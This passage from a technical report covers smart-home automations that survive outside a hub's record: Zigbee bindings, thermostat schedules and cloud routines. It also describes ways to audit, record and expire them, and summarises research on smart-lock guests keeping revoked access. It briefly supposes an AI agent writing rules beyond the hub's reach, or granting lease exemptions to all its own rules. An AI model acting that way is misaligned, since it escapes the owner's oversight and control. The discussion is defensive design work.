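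Even renaming a device can keep a rule running after its lease ends. Zigbee2MQTT accepts device names in bind and unbind requests, but the binding itself contains permanent addresses. Suppose the central record lists a button as "guest_button" and someone renames it "study_button". When the lease ends, the hub sends an unbind request for "guest_button". The request fails because no device has that name anymore, and the button works as before.

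Editing a tag leaves the entry in place but makes it less useful. An agent tidying the record might replace "guest's visit, ends 23 January" with "guest-room comfort" and remove the end date as well. Nobody reading the entry would then know when the rule should have ended.

### Ten products with access that owners couldn't withdraw

The closest measured case concerns access rights, such as a guest's permission to open a lock. *Perils and Mitigation of Security Risks of Cooperation in Mobile-as-a-Gateway IoT* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2022) examined eight smart locks and two item trackers that connect to a phone by Bluetooth and use it to exchange messages with the manufacturer's cloud. When an owner withdraws a guest's access in the cloud, the change may have to reach the device through the guest's own phone.

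The researchers reverse-engineered the products' communication and built working attacks in which they acted as a guest or another authorized user with a modified app. They found that permissions lose detail when the cloud passes them to the device. The cloud keeps each user's identity, role and permissions, and who invited whom, but the device may keep only a secret key and a few attributes.

All ten products let a temporary user keep permanent access. Four also let that user pass access on to other people, and one lock let a guest carry out an administrator's commands. The causes varied:

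| Product | Why access survived |
|---|---|
| Kwikset Aura | A guest could add an access code that the lock never shared with the cloud. It still worked after the owner had revoked the guest's account and removed the guest's phone from the lock. |
| Level | A guest could save the original message granting access and send it to the lock again after the owner had withdrawn access |
| August and Yale | A user with owner rights could add an offline key without informing the cloud. It survived even after another owner had synchronized the lock. |
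| Ultraloq, Honeywell, Schlage, Geonfino, Tile and Chipolo | The products shared keys that never changed, so a former guest could keep using them |

According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier research had shown that a guest could keep access to a lock by preventing the revocation update from reaching it, but only until another user's phone delivered the update. This is like a deletion waiting for an unreachable device. In the new attacks, access could survive a successful update, so it could continue indefinitely.

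The Kwikset lock also shows how a provenance tag can mislead. It listed each paired phone by a name that the phone supplied, so a guest could choose the owner's name. The owner might then leave the guest's phone in place or delete the wrong one. A tag that an agent writes about itself would have the same weakness.

The researchers chose popular products and tried to defeat them, so the result doesn't show how often access survives by accident. Seven vendors had acknowledged the reports at the time of writing, and four had fixed their products.

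As a remedy, the team designed a protocol that makes each user's phone deliver the latest permissions before it can use the device:

1. The phone gets a token from the cloud and presents it to the device.
2. The device replies with its current permissions and a random number, both encrypted so that the phone can't read or change them.
3. The phone forwards this message to the cloud.
4. The cloud compares the device's permissions with its own and sends back the differences, the same random number and a temporary key for the phone.
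5. The phone passes the differences to the device, which applies them only if the random number matches and nobody has altered the message.

The device also deletes temporary permissions by its own clock. In the test version, they lasted 30 seconds (T_p) and the random number lasted 20 (T_n). Zhou and colleagues proved that the permissions on the device are always empty, expired or a faithful copy of ones that were current in the cloud at an earlier time t′, where:

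t − t′ ≤ T_p + T_n

After an owner withdraws someone's access, that person can therefore keep it for at most 50 seconds. The proof assumes that the cloud and the device follow the protocol. The limit doesn't apply to owners, who can have much longer or unlimited permissions so that they can get in during an internet outage.

In ten test runs, the update took 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 seconds for the August and Yale protocol. The researchers attribute part of the difference to slow Bluetooth communication and unoptimized software.

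Access rights resemble automations in that a detailed record in one place describes a simpler entry in a device, the device has to work offline, and a withdrawal has no effect until it reaches the device. But a right to open a door does nothing until someone arrives to use it, and the protocol delivers the update during that visit. The bedside button is similar, because it wakes whenever someone presses it. A thermostat's timetable runs without a visitor, so the heating comes on at 6:30 a.m. without a phone having to fetch new permissions first. The thermostat could still check an end date of its own, but a 30-second limit would be far too short, since even a brief internet outage would stop the heating.

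## How can rules outside the record be found?

A hub can find some rules outside the record by read-back, which means requesting the rules that devices and clouds store. Someone has to find the rest by watching for changes in the house that have no known cause. Read-back is usually faster, and it can find a rule before the rule next runs.

### Reading a Zigbee switch's bindings

A hub reads a switch's bindings by sending it a request called Mgmt_Bind_req. Its only field, a start index, gives the position in the binding table where the reply should begin. In Silicon Labs' demonstration on the switch that controls two lamps, a request with start index 0 returns the number of entries and both bindings. If a table is too long for one message, the hub has to send more requests with higher start indexes, and a program that stops after the first reply will miss the remaining entries.

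The request can have four results:

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Success, with a list of entries | The switch has these bindings |
| Success, with zero entries | The binding table is empty |
| "Not supported" | The switch can't report its table, which may still contain bindings |
| No reply | The switch may be asleep, out of range or without power |

Only a successful response with zero entries is evidence that the switch has no bindings. A program would mislead the owner if it also showed an empty list in the last two cases.

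The Connectivity Standards Alliance's 2023 specification is inconsistent about whether a device must answer a request to list its bindings. A table of commands marks support as mandatory, but the command's description still calls it optional, with devices that lack it replying "not supported". That wording may be left over from older editions, since, according to the document, two related commands became mandatory only with revision 21, in 2015. Older switches may therefore be unable to report their bindings. Switches that can report them will answer any device on the network, even in the restricted mode that limits who may write a binding, so an owner could use a separate audit tool instead of the hub.

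### What Zigbee hub programs display

In Home Assistant's own Zigbee software, each device has a Bindings tab that lists devices and groups the user could bind, with buttons to bind or unbind them. The instructions don't describe a list of existing bindings. The software also draws a map of the network, but its lines show radio connections and their quality, so a line between a switch and a lamp doesn't mean that one controls the other.

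Zigbee2MQTT does display a device's bindings, but the list may come from an outdated saved copy.

Missing button presses can also be a clue to a rule outside the record. Home Assistant normally binds remotes to the hub so that it receives their button presses. Some remotes can hold only one binding, so their owners have to remove the hub's before adding a lamp's. If a remote still controls a lamp but the hub no longer receives its presses, someone has probably bound the remote directly to the lamp.

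A lamp can store its own pairing with a Green Power switch, which has no battery. A request for binding tables would miss that pairing, so it has to be found another way. Home Assistant has supported these switches since its November 2026 release but can't bind them or manage their functions.

### Reading Z-Wave associations

Home Assistant users often connect Z-Wave devices through Z-Wave JS, an open-source program whose interface shows each device's associations on a Groups tab. In *Z-Wave JS UI*, a thread on the Home Assistant forum, the owner of several Zooz switches posted a log of the program reading one of them. The program sent seven requests in less than 0.3 seconds:

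1. It requested the number of association groups. The switch had one.
2. It requested the members of that group. The only member was device 1, the hub, and the group had no room for another.
3. It repeated both requests for associations that can include an endpoint, with the same result.
4. It requested the group's name, the commands it sends and its general purpose. The name was "Lifeline".

The replies contained no author or date.

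The owner was puzzled because the program's product database listed more groups for this switch, and another user's switch of the same model had three. According to Zooz, the owner's list was short because the switch had joined through Z-Wave Long Range, which doesn't support direct associations by default. The list was therefore correct, although the participants had first suspected faulty firmware. The other user's switch also reported a group missing from the database, so an audit should use the groups that the device itself reports.

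Z-Wave doesn't require a device to offer any group beyond the lifeline. A sleeping battery-powered sensor may also take hours to answer.

### Reading schedules and Matter bindings

A hub requests a Zigbee thermostat's timetable with the Get Weekly Schedule command. Silicon Labs' *Cluster Commands* shows that the request specifies the days and the kind of setpoint to return. The values FF and 03 request all seven days, the away timetable, and both heating and cooling. A narrower request, such as deCONZ's, can return a correct but incomplete answer.

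The schedule commands are optional in Zigbee, so a thermostat may follow a schedule that it can't report through them. Another optional command, Get Relay Status Log, retrieves a log of the relays that switch the heating or cooling. If the thermostat keeps one, the log could help reveal heating that ran while the hub was off.

A Matter thermostat with the newer schedule feature stores its schedules in a list that controllers can read. A separate value identifies the active schedule. If this value is empty, no schedule is running, even if the list contains several. A controller should also read the presets that the schedule uses.

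The controller can find Matter bindings by reading the binding list on each endpoint that has one. With administrator rights, it can also check the access lists of lamps and plugs for switches that have permission to control them. If a switch is shared with another fabric, an empty result may not cover that fabric's bindings.

Some rules cannot be read with a standard request. To read a script on a Shelly relay or the 16 events on a Milesight heating device, the hub needs software written for that product. An owner may have to open the manufacturer's app or look at the device's own screen.

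Even a complete answer doesn't show who or what created the rule. An owner can compare it with the agent's log or an old backup of the hub. If the agent logged the exact addresses, endpoints and cluster it wrote, a match would be strong evidence of where a binding came from. Without those details, the log might contain only "set up heater button", which could describe several bindings.

### What a thermostat can reveal about its last change

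A thermostat may be able to report why its temperature setting changed, even if it can't report its timetable. Matter.js describes three optional values for this, which Zigbee thermostats can also have:

| Value | Content |
|---|---|
| Setpoint change source | Manual (0), schedule (1) or external (2) |
| Setpoint change amount | The difference from the previous setpoint, if known |
| Setpoint change timestamp | When the thermostat recorded the change |

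"Manual" means that a person used the thermostat itself, "schedule" means its internal program, and "external" means a command from outside the thermostat. When a hub and a thermostat have competing timetables, an owner who sees "schedule" would know to check the thermostat.

These values could also help in the example house. The hub deleted the guest-room timetable at noon on 23 January, so an owner who reads the thermostat the next day finds an empty timetable and a setpoint of 21°C. If the thermostat supports all three values and nobody has adjusted it since, the values show a scheduled rise of 4 degrees at 6:30 the previous morning. The owner can then tell that a deleted timetable left the room warm.

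The source value doesn't identify which schedule or controller made the change. "External" could mean the hub, the manufacturer's cloud or another company's app. The thermostat also reports only the latest change. If someone turns the dial at breakfast, a hub that checks once a day could read "manual" and miss the scheduled change from the night before.

*Bosch Radiator thermostat II*, another Home Assistant forum thread, describes this in practice. The user who started it couldn't delete the factory schedule on their radiator valves. The valves needed a factory reset before they could join Zigbee2MQTT, and the reset restored the schedule. The user wanted to leave manual changes in place for 90 minutes but override scheduled ones, and at first couldn't tell them apart. The user later recalled that the setpoint source changes from "external" to "schedule" when the factory schedule takes over,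 which made the schedule's changes easy to detect, although the valve reported them with a delay. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a hub should wait before classifying a change.

### Can software trace a change to its cause?

For other devices, the hub has to work out the cause itself. It can compare each change with its rules and the commands it has sent, and people in the household can add what they remember doing. A change that none of these explains may come from a rule outside the record, or from a faulty sensor, a forgotten button press or an intruder.

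An ordinary log may not be enough for this comparison. In *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things*, Wang, Hassan and colleagues (2018) found that the logs of several smart-home platforms recorded events without linking them to causes. A log might show motion at 11:13 and a light turning on at 11:14, but not whether the motion caused the light to turn on.

Their system, ProvThings, adds these links on SmartThings:

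1. Before an automation program runs, ProvThings inserts extra instructions into its code. It does the same for the device handlers, which translate between the SmartThings cloud and the physical devices.
2. While the programs run, the extra instructions record which event started each one, which data it used and which commands it sent.
3. A server combines these records into a graph that connects every command to its causes.
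4. Someone who wants to know why a door unlocked can follow the graph backward from the unlock command.

In one of the researchers' scenarios, a malicious app downloads the word "unlock" on 1 April and uses it on 1 May, when everyone is out. The graph connects the two events although they are a month apart.

The researchers tested ProvThings with 26 attacks they had programmed themselves. Two of the researchers first worked out by hand what each graph should contain, and ProvThings reproduced every element. This 100% coverage means that the explanations were complete, not that ProvThings would detect every attack by itself. In tests with physical devices, ProvThings added about 5% to the time between an event and the resulting action. Storing the 500 events that a busy home produces in a day would take about 260 kilobytes.

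ProvThings can't explain a rule that bypasses the platform, and Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that do so from their study. If a bound button turns on a lamp, ProvThings can record the lamp's new state but finds no command that caused it. This could mislead the support worker in one of the paper's examples, who searches for "off" commands because a customer's kitchen light keeps turning off. If there are none, Wang and colleagues consider a hardware fault very likely. But a direct binding, a timer in the lamp or a routine in the manufacturer's cloud could also turn the light off without a recorded command, so the worker should check for these before replacing the lamp.

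The prototype would also need new code today, because SmartThings has since retired the type of program it modified.

### Learning what is normal in a house

Fu, Zeng and Du (2021), in *HAWatcher*, took a different approach. Their system learns which events and states normally go together, then reports exceptions. It uses two kinds of pattern:

event A → event B within 60 seconds

event A → state B is true at that moment

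HAWatcher uses patterns that a home's devices should follow. For example, a motion sensor's signal should lead to a light turning on, and a fan should turn on only when the carbon dioxide level is above 950 parts per million. It takes some patterns from the home's automation programs. It proposes others based on the types of devices in each room and keeps those that pass a statistical test against the home's event log.

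The researchers installed HAWatcher in four homes, where it learned for three weeks and was tested for one. In the largest home, which had 23 devices and 17 automation programs, it tested 2,398 possible patterns against 22,655 events and ended up with 130. The researchers then added 24 kinds of artificial fault and attack to the test week. On average, 97.83% of the alarms were correct (precision), and HAWatcher found 94.12% of the faults and attacks (recall). It raised four false alarms that week, compared with 722 and 1,116 for two standard methods.

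Part of this test closely resembles the search for unrecorded rules. The researchers wrote a "ghost" program that HAWatcher didn't know about and had it turn on a fan, a lamp and a ceiling light 50 times each. HAWatcher detected all 150 commands, because the fan came on without high carbon dioxide and the lights came on without movement.

The ghost program sent its commands through SmartThings, but HAWatcher detected them from the devices' state reports. It could detect a rule in a vendor cloud or a direct binding in the same way, if the device reports its state to the hub. However, the ghost commands were easier to detect because they came at random times. An unrecorded rule that turned on the same lamp whenever someone entered the room would fit the learned pattern and raise no alarm.

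HAWatcher could also miss a rule that was already running when its three-week learning period began. Fu and colleagues assume that almost nothing abnormal happens during that period. Suppose an orphaned rule turns on a lamp in an empty room every afternoon. The pattern "lamp on → someone is moving" then fails every afternoon, and HAWatcher may reject it, leaving no pattern for the rule to violate. The learning period should therefore follow a read-back audit, not replace one.

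The table applies both designs to the rules in the example house, assuming the rules are still active after the guest has left and the devices report to the hub. Its entries are inferences from the designs, not test results.

| Rule | ProvThings | HAWatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Hall light, in the hub | Shows the sensor event and the rule | Treats it as normal |
| Guest-room heating, in the thermostat | Shows a new setpoint without a command | Probably misses it, because it can't learn slow effects such as a room warming up |
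| Heater button, in a direct binding | Shows the plug turning on without a command | Probably raises no alarm, because the person pressing the button also triggers the motion sensor |
| Front door, in the lock maker's cloud | Shows the door unlocking without a command | Raises an alarm if it has learned that the door unlocks only when someone is home |

Neither system would identify the machine that stores the rule, so after an alarm about the front door, the owner would still have to find the routine in the lock maker's account.

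*SmartBench* (2026) tests whether language models can recognize such anomalies in descriptions of device states, some of which contain a fault or hazard. Its categories include conflicting settings, a lock whose state doesn't match the door's, and a device whose displayed status contradicts its measurements. A model that recognized these could point an owner to a suspicious device, but it would still need read-back to determine whether a stored rule was responsible.

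### How long someone has to watch

Observation can find only rules that run while someone is watching. If a rule runs exactly every 30 days and the watch starts on a random day, a seven-day watch has a 7 in 30 chance of including it, or about 23%. A rule that depends on something irregular, such as the weather, is harder to catch. If it has a 1 in 30 chance of running on any given day, the chance of seeing it within d days is:

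1 − (29/30)^d

| Length of the watch | Rule runs exactly every 30 days | Rule has a 1 in 30 chance each day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 23% | 21% |
| 14 days | 47% | 38% |
| 30 days | 100% | 64% |
| 90 days | 100% | 95% |

These are upper limits, because the hub also has to detect the change. If it detects only half of all changes, the 23% falls to about 12%. A rule that runs only in frost won't appear if the hub is watched in July, however often the rule runs on average over the year.

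In the Bosch thread, one user found that a valve opened at exactly 11 a.m. on Saturdays and Sundays. Another had used the same model for 24 hours without seeing any sign of a schedule, but decided to wait until Saturday at 11 before drawing a conclusion. The second user's valve was in manual mode, in which the schedule doesn't run, so they might have seen nothing on the weekend either.

A rule that runs every day can still be hard to pick out. Suppose a bound button turns a lamp on or off 30 times a day, and an unrecorded rule does so once. The hub then has 31 unexplained changes a day, and someone who investigates one at random has about a 3% chance of picking the one the rule made.

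Regular timing makes the rule much easier to find. If people press the button at random over 16 waking hours, or 960 minutes, the chance of at least one press in any particular minute is about 3.1% a day. The number of minutes that would have a press on every one of d days by coincidence is therefore about:

960 × 0.031^d

This gives an expected 0.9 coincidences after two days, 0.03 after three and less than 0.001 after four. If the lamp changes at 5:30 p.m. on four days in a row, coincidence is a poor explanation. If a hub checks the lamp only every five minutes, more presses fall into each interval, and the expected number takes five days to drop to about 0.01.

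However, someone may press the button at almost the same time every night before bed, so the owner should compare the time of the change with the household's routine. The owner should also compare it with sunset, since a rule tied to sunset runs at a slightly different time each day.

### An order for auditing a real home

A practical audit starts with the devices, continues with the links between them and the cloud accounts, and ends with observation. Each step should begin with locks, heaters and water valves, because a forgotten rule there can do the most harm.

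1. **Devices.** Walk through the home and list every connected device, including any that the hub shows as unavailable or doesn't show at all. Read the schedules, timers and scripts on thermostats, valves, relays and controllers. If the hub can't read a device, use its screen or the manufacturer's app, and note "unknown" if neither shows its rules.
2. **Links.** Wake each battery-powered button and sensor, then read its bindings or associations. Leave out the ordinary connections to the hub. For bindings to a group, also list the group's members. Test any remote that controls something without the hub receiving its presses.
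3. **Clouds.** Open the account for each manufacturer and voice assistant in the company's own app, and check both its routines and its linked services. Ask other members of the household about their accounts.
4. **Observation.** Keep a log of unexplained changes for at least a week that includes a weekend, or a month if the home might have monthly rules. Look for changes that recur at the same time or always follow the same event.

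In the example house, an owner who followed these steps on Saturday, 24 January, would find the empty timetable and the 21°C setpoint in the first step. The second step would reveal the binding between the bedside button and the heater's plug, and the third would reveal the weekday routine in the lock maker's cloud. The owner could then delete the routine before it unlocked the door again on Monday.

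If a change still has no known cause, the owner can narrow down what is triggering it by switching things off. The owner can first turn off the hub's automations but leave the hub recording. If the change still occurs at its usual time, the owner can disconnect the home from the internet before it is next due. If the change then stops, it probably came from a cloud. If it continues, it probably comes from a device, a direct binding or another hub in the home. The owner should leave leak, smoke and security automations running during these tests. The owner should also repeat each test, because a rule may not have been due that day.

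## How can such rules be prevented or made to expire?

An audit finds a rule only after someone has stored it, and the owner does much of the work. A hub could do more of that work by keeping agents from storing rules elsewhere or by making those rules expire. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub-run rules only | The agent has no tools that store rules in devices or clouds | The agent's automations stop when the hub fails | Rules that people, other apps and the devices themselves create |
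| Record before writing | The hub saves an entry and an undo command before it writes a rule elsewhere | Extra messages, and code for each kind of device | Writes that bypass the hub, and clouds that offer no way to delete |
| Actions that end by themselves | The device counts down or checks an end time | The hub has to repeat the action for a recurring rule | Direct bindings and most cloud routines |
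| Regular reconciliation | The hub compares its record with the rules it can read | Radio traffic, battery power and decisions about unfamiliar rules | Rules that devices and clouds don't report |

### Letting agents create only rules that the hub runs

An AI agent can act only through the tools its software gives it. One tool might create a hub automation, while others send a Zigbee bind request or write a thermostat's schedule. If the owner withholds every tool that stores rules outside the hub, the agent has to build its automations in the hub, where a lease can stop them.

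In the example house, the hub itself would then send the temperature changes, the heater commands and the unlock command. These commands would end at noon on 23 January, but the hub would also have to lower the guest room's setpoint then.

Deciding which tools to withhold takes care, because some general-purpose tools can also store rules. For example, Home Assistant's text command for Alexa could probably create a routine. A hub automation can also have a bind request or a schedule command as its action. The central record would list that automation correctly, but each run would store another rule outside the hub. The hub should therefore check the actions in every new automation.

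Hoffner and Kaufman (2024), in *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources*, describe a gate where such a check could take place. They consider homes in which residents, the homeowner, the local council and the energy supplier all contribute rules. A new rule goes through these steps:

1. Someone proposes a rule, such as keeping Joe's room between 21 and 23 degrees while Joe is home.
2. The system checks the rule's syntax and whether this person may read the conditions and change the settings that the rule uses.
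3. It compares the rule with the existing ones. If two rules conflict, a policy determines whether to drop the new one, warn its author or refer the decision to someone with more authority.
4. The system adds the rule to its list, with the author's name as the source.
5. At a quiet moment, the new list replaces the one in use.

A rule administrator supervises the process, either deciding every case or letting software apply the policy and deciding only the cases it can't resolve. Permissions cover conditions in the home, such as a room's temperature, rather than particular devices. For example, a resident may set the temperature only above 5 degrees, to keep the homeowner's pipes from freezing.

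An AI agent would fit easily into this design because the system already includes a program that observes residents, detects habits and proposes rules based on them. Hoffner and Kaufman suggest resolving conflicts with a family tree of rule sources, in which a parent's rules override a child's. An owner could therefore place the agent below every person in the household.

The stored name provides the "who" of a provenance tag, but a lease would need an additional check. Each user presents a signed ticket with an expiry date, and the system checks the user's permissions when it adds a rule but not when the rule runs. A tenant's rule could therefore keep working after the owner had withdrawn the tenant's permission. A hub could prevent this by checking the permission and the end date immediately before each action.

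The gate also controls only the requests that pass through it. Hoffner and Kaufman place a gateway between the home's devices and the outside world so that nobody can command a device directly. But most households have wall buttons, manufacturers' apps and shared accounts. A guest who pairs a remote with a lamp by Touchlink would bypass the gate.

### Recording every outside write with its undo command

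When an agent does need to store a rule in a device or a cloud, the hub can prepare for the rule's end before the rule exists:

1. The hub reads the rules that the device currently stores.
2. It saves an entry marked "planned", with the tag, the lease and the command that will undo the change.
3. It writes the rule to the device.
4. It reads the device again and marks the entry "active" if the rule is there.
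5. When the lease ends, it marks the entry "ending", sends the undo command and keeps trying until a read-back confirms that the rule is gone. Only then does it delete the entry.

The order matters if the hub loses power between saving the entry and writing the rule. Writing the rule first could leave an unrecorded rule, whereas saving the entry first can at worst leave an entry for a rule that doesn't exist, which the next read-back will reveal. Databases also log a change before making it, a technique called write-ahead logging, so that they can recover from crashes.

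This procedure would have helped with the guest's heater button, which was asleep when its lease ended. The entry would have stayed in the record as "ending", and the hub would have saved the pending request on disk so a restart couldn't erase it. When someone bumped the button on Saturday morning, the heater might still have turned on once, but the hub could have removed the binding while the button was awake.

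Each kind of rule needs its own undo command and its own saved details:

| Outside write | How to undo it | What to save first |
|---|---|---|
| Zigbee binding | Send an unbind request with the same source, cluster and destination | Every entry that the bind instruction created, with permanent addresses |
| Z-Wave association | Remove the target from the association group | The group number, the target's ID and any endpoint |
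| Matter binding | Remove the entry from the switch, and the switch's permission from the lamp if no other link needs it | Both entries |
| Zigbee thermostat timetable | Write the previous timetable back, or clear the whole week | The previous timetable and setpoint |
| Matter thermostat schedule | Make another schedule active, or none, and then delete this one | The schedule's handle and the previously active schedule |
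| Cloud routine | Delete or deactivate it, if the cloud allows this | The routine's ID and the account that holds it |

Silicon Labs' version of the Zigbee command for clearing a timetable doesn't let the sender choose which days to clear, so it would also erase days that someone other than the agent had set. Restoring the saved timetable is safer, unless someone has edited the timetable in the meantime. Before restoring it, the hub should compare the current version with the one it wrote and, if they differ, ask the owner what to do.

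A similar mistake can happen with bindings. If the owner had bound the bedside button to the plug a year earlier, the agent's request would change nothing, but when the agent's lease ended, the undo command would remove the owner's link. The first read-back would show that the link already existed.

An agent can't fully undo some writes. For example, it can't delete an automation through Google's Home MCP. A strict hub would refuse to create any rule that it couldn't later remove. For the front door, the agent would then have to build the rule in the hub or ask the owner to create the routine and set a reminder to delete it.

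The hub could also refuse to act on any rule that isn't in the record. *Ruledger* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) does this for rules that run on outside services such as IFTTT. The system saves each rule in a distributed ledger, a shared log whose contents several computers have to agree on, before sending the rule to the service. When the service later requests an action, the system checks the ledger for the rule and for the event that should have triggered it, and blocks the action if the check fails. A routine that someone added directly to the IFTTT account should therefore have no effect on the devices.

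Fan and colleagues designed Ruledger to stop attackers who forge events or misuse access tokens, but its checks could also refuse an action whose lease had ended. In tests with IFTTT, the checks increased the delay by about 12.5% and reduced the number of requests the system could handle by about 6.5%. The bigger drawback is that device makers would have to run Ruledger's software in their clouds. Ruledger also couldn't stop a bound button or a thermostat's own schedule, since neither sends a request through a cloud.

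### Using actions that end by themselves

If a device counts down to the end of an action, the hub doesn't need to reach it again. One example is a thermostat hold, which pauses the schedule. Some Matter thermostats let a controller set the length of the hold in minutes and read its exact end, which the thermostat calculates in seconds:

end of hold = current time + 60 × length in minutes

A hub could heat the guest room using such holds. Every morning at 6:30 it would set the thermostat to 21°C and start a 930-minute hold, which would end at 10 p.m. It would stop sending holds after 23 January. If the hub broke down during the visit, the current hold would still end that evening. However, a schedule normally changes the setpoint only at its next transition, so the owner should test whether the thermostat returns to the lower temperature as soon as the hold ends.

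Matter 1.6 lets a controller send a thermostat a time-limited suggestion to use one of its presets, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*. The thermostat checks the suggestion against the user's preferences and current conditions before it acts. It can decline the suggestion if, for instance, someone has just turned the dial, and it reports a standard reason. Because the thermostat can decline, suggestions suit comfort settings but are not a reliable way to keep pipes from freezing.

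A request to add a thermostat suggestion contains the preset, an optional start time and an expiry in minutes, according to Google's *ThermostatTrait.AddThermostatSuggestionCommand.Request*. The thermostat stores the suggestion with an ID, the preset, and the start and expiry times. Google's *ThermostatTrait.ThermostatSuggestionStruct* lists no field for the sender, so the stored suggestion does not show where it came from.

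The main standards offer different kinds of self-ending actions:

| Standard | What can end by itself | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Zigbee | A thermostat hold with a set length, and a command that turns a device on and later off again | Both are optional, and the on-off countdown can't exceed about 109 minutes |
| Matter | The same two, and thermostat suggestions since version 1.6 | All three are optional |
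| Z-Wave | A stored command with a start time and a duration | The device has to support the Schedule commands |
| BACnet | A schedule with start and end dates | Its last value can stay in the priority slot |

Of the four, only BACnet includes an end date in an ordinary weekly schedule. OPC Foundation's *7.17 BACnetScheduleType*, which translates BACnet objects for use in industrial software, marks the schedule's date range as mandatory.

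None of these features ends a direct binding, but a timer on the receiving device can limit the damage. If the heater's plug always switches off after two hours, the orphaned button binding remains, but an accidental press uses only about 1.2 kWh instead of leaving the heater on for weeks.

### Reconciling the record with the devices

Of the four remedies, only reconciliation can deal with rules the hub had no part in creating. If the hub reads every device once a day, a rule written at a random time goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average and 24 at most, provided the device answers and reports the rule. More frequent reads shorten this delay but use more battery power.

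Matter now includes a detailed procedure for this. Its Joint Fabric feature lets controllers from different companies manage one shared fabric. One of these controllers, the anchor administrator, keeps a list called the Joint Fabric Datastore. The list contains the fabric's devices, groups, access permissions and bindings. Every binding has one of four states, which Matter.js describes:

| State | Meaning |
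|---|---|
| Pending | The datastore contains the new binding, but the device hasn't confirmed it |
| Committed | The device has accepted the binding |
| Delete-pending | An administrator has requested removal, but the device may still hold the binding |
| Commit-failed | The change didn't work, and the entry contains an error code |

To add a binding, an administrator sends the request to the datastore, which saves the entry as pending before it writes to the switch. To remove one, the datastore marks the entry as delete-pending and deletes it only after the switch has removed the binding. This procedure, from a published standard, is the record-first method without the tag and the lease.

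An administrator can also request a node refresh, in which the datastore reads a device and compares the two lists. For bindings, the result depends on the state of the entry:

| Entry in the datastore | Binding on the switch | What the refresh does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Present | Adds the binding to the datastore |
| Pending | Absent | Writes the binding to the switch |
| Delete-pending | Present | Removes the binding from the switch |
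| Commit-failed, with a permanent error | Present or absent | Removes the entry from the datastore |
| Commit-failed, with a temporary error such as a timeout | Present or absent | Leaves the problem for a later refresh |
| Committed | Absent | Nothing specified |

The measure in the first row adds unrecorded rules to the record. Suppose a heating technician with temporary access to the fabric binds a hallway switch to a fan and doesn't tell anyone. The next refresh copies the binding into the datastore. The new entry lists the switch, its endpoint, the fan and the entry's state, but not the technician. It also has a timestamp for the last change of state, which for a copied binding would probably be the time of the refresh. An owner could easily mistake this for the time someone created the rule.

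The binding is now in the record, but it looks like one that the owner made. If the owner later ends the technician's access, nothing in the entry shows that this binding should end too. A central record that uses the datastore should therefore label such an entry "found on 24 January, creator unknown" and prompt the owner to review it. Deleting the rule automatically would be risky, because it might close a valve when a pipe leaks.

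The procedure can also turn a failed deletion into an ordinary entry. Suppose an agent's lease ends and the datastore tries to remove the binding:

1. The switch rejects the removal with a permanent error, and the entry changes from delete-pending to commit-failed.
2. The next refresh removes the commit-failed entry from the datastore, although the binding is still on the switch.
3. The refresh after that finds a binding without an entry and adds it.

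The orphaned rule is back in the record, and its entry doesn't show that anyone tried to delete it. Failed additions and failed deletions share the same state, so even before step 2 the state alone doesn't show which one failed. A hub could avoid this by logging every requested deletion itself.

The last row of the table covers the opposite problem, where the datastore lists a rule that the device no longer holds. If someone resets a leak sensor and erases its binding to the valve, the steps for bindings don't remove or restore the committed entry, so the datastore would still list the protection. Access permissions are less prone to this because the refresh replaces most of the datastore's entries for a device with those it reads from the device.

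These steps come from Matter 1.5.1, in which the datastore was provisional, and later editions may correct them. Joint Fabric is optional in Matter 1.6. Two fabrics can merge only if both support it, as CableLabs, a cable industry laboratory that helped develop the feature, explains in *What Is Joint Fabric?* (2026).

The datastore covers only the shared fabric. According to CableLabs, a Matter device must be able to belong to at least five fabrics, and a Joint Fabric counts as one. A switch could therefore hold bindings in four other fabrics that the datastore doesn't list. The datastore also omits thermostat schedules and cloud routines. In the example house, it could cover only the heater button, and only if the button and the plug were Matter devices.

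### When an expiring rule could do harm

Many people create direct bindings so that their lights keep working when the hub fails. A household moving its hub to a new computer might be without it for three days, and if the agent had built all the light switches as hub automations, none of them would work. The same applies to heating in winter. If the lease lapsed on a rule that closes the main water valve when a sensor detects a leak, the damage could cost far more than leaving a forgotten rule in place.

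The valve rule is riskier to let lapse than to leave in force. On the rough assumptions that a home has a 2% chance of a serious leak each year and that the rule would prevent €10,000 of damage, a lapse that goes unnoticed for a year has an expected loss of €200. Restoring the rule after 30 days reduces that to about €16. Leaving it in force costs almost nothing. The front-door routine is riskier to leave in force, because it saves a guest a little trouble for two weeks and then unlocks an empty house every weekday.

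This is a good argument against giving every rule the same lease, but a much weaker one against using leases at all. The hub could exempt safety rules and rules for basic light switches from expiry but keep them in the record with a tag. A person should have to approve each exemption, because an agent that could grant its own might exempt every rule it wrote. The hub should also test exempt rules periodically, since a reset can still erase them.

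For other rules, the hub can ask the owner whether to renew a lease before it ends. Thirty rules with 14-day leases would produce about 780 prompts a year, and most people would soon approve them without reading them. One-year leases would produce only 30, which the hub could combine into a single annual review. Letting the agent answer the prompts would save the owner work but remove the human check that the lease was meant to provide.

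A device that stores its own lease can also keep working through a hub failure. If the hub renews the lease at regular intervals, the device can manage without the hub for at least:

length of the lease − time between renewals

A 30-day lease that the hub renews every day survives a 29-day outage, but it also lets an orphaned rule run for up to 30 days after the hub has lost the rule's entry. A household could accept that for a reading lamp and choose a much shorter lease for a door.

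The state a device returns to when a lease ends matters as much as the end date. A heater should switch off and a door should stay locked, while a thermostat needs a moderate temperature to return to. Electric car chargers already have such a fallback. The *ocpp/v2_1/datatype/charging_profile* reference page describes the profiles a management system uses to send charging limits to a charger under version 2.1 of the Open Charge Point Protocol. A profile can have an end date and a maximum time for which it remains valid offline. Each profile also has a level, and the valid profile with the highest level applies.

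Suppose a charger has a permanent profile at level 0 that allows 10 amperes and a temporary one at level 1 that allows 32 amperes until 23 January. The temporary profile also has an offline limit of 900 seconds. If the charger loses its connection on 15 January, it drops to 10 amperes after 15 minutes. When the connection returns, the 32-ampere profile applies again, unless it is set to stay invalid once the limit has passed. Without the offline limit, the temporary profile keeps working through the outage and ends on 23 January.

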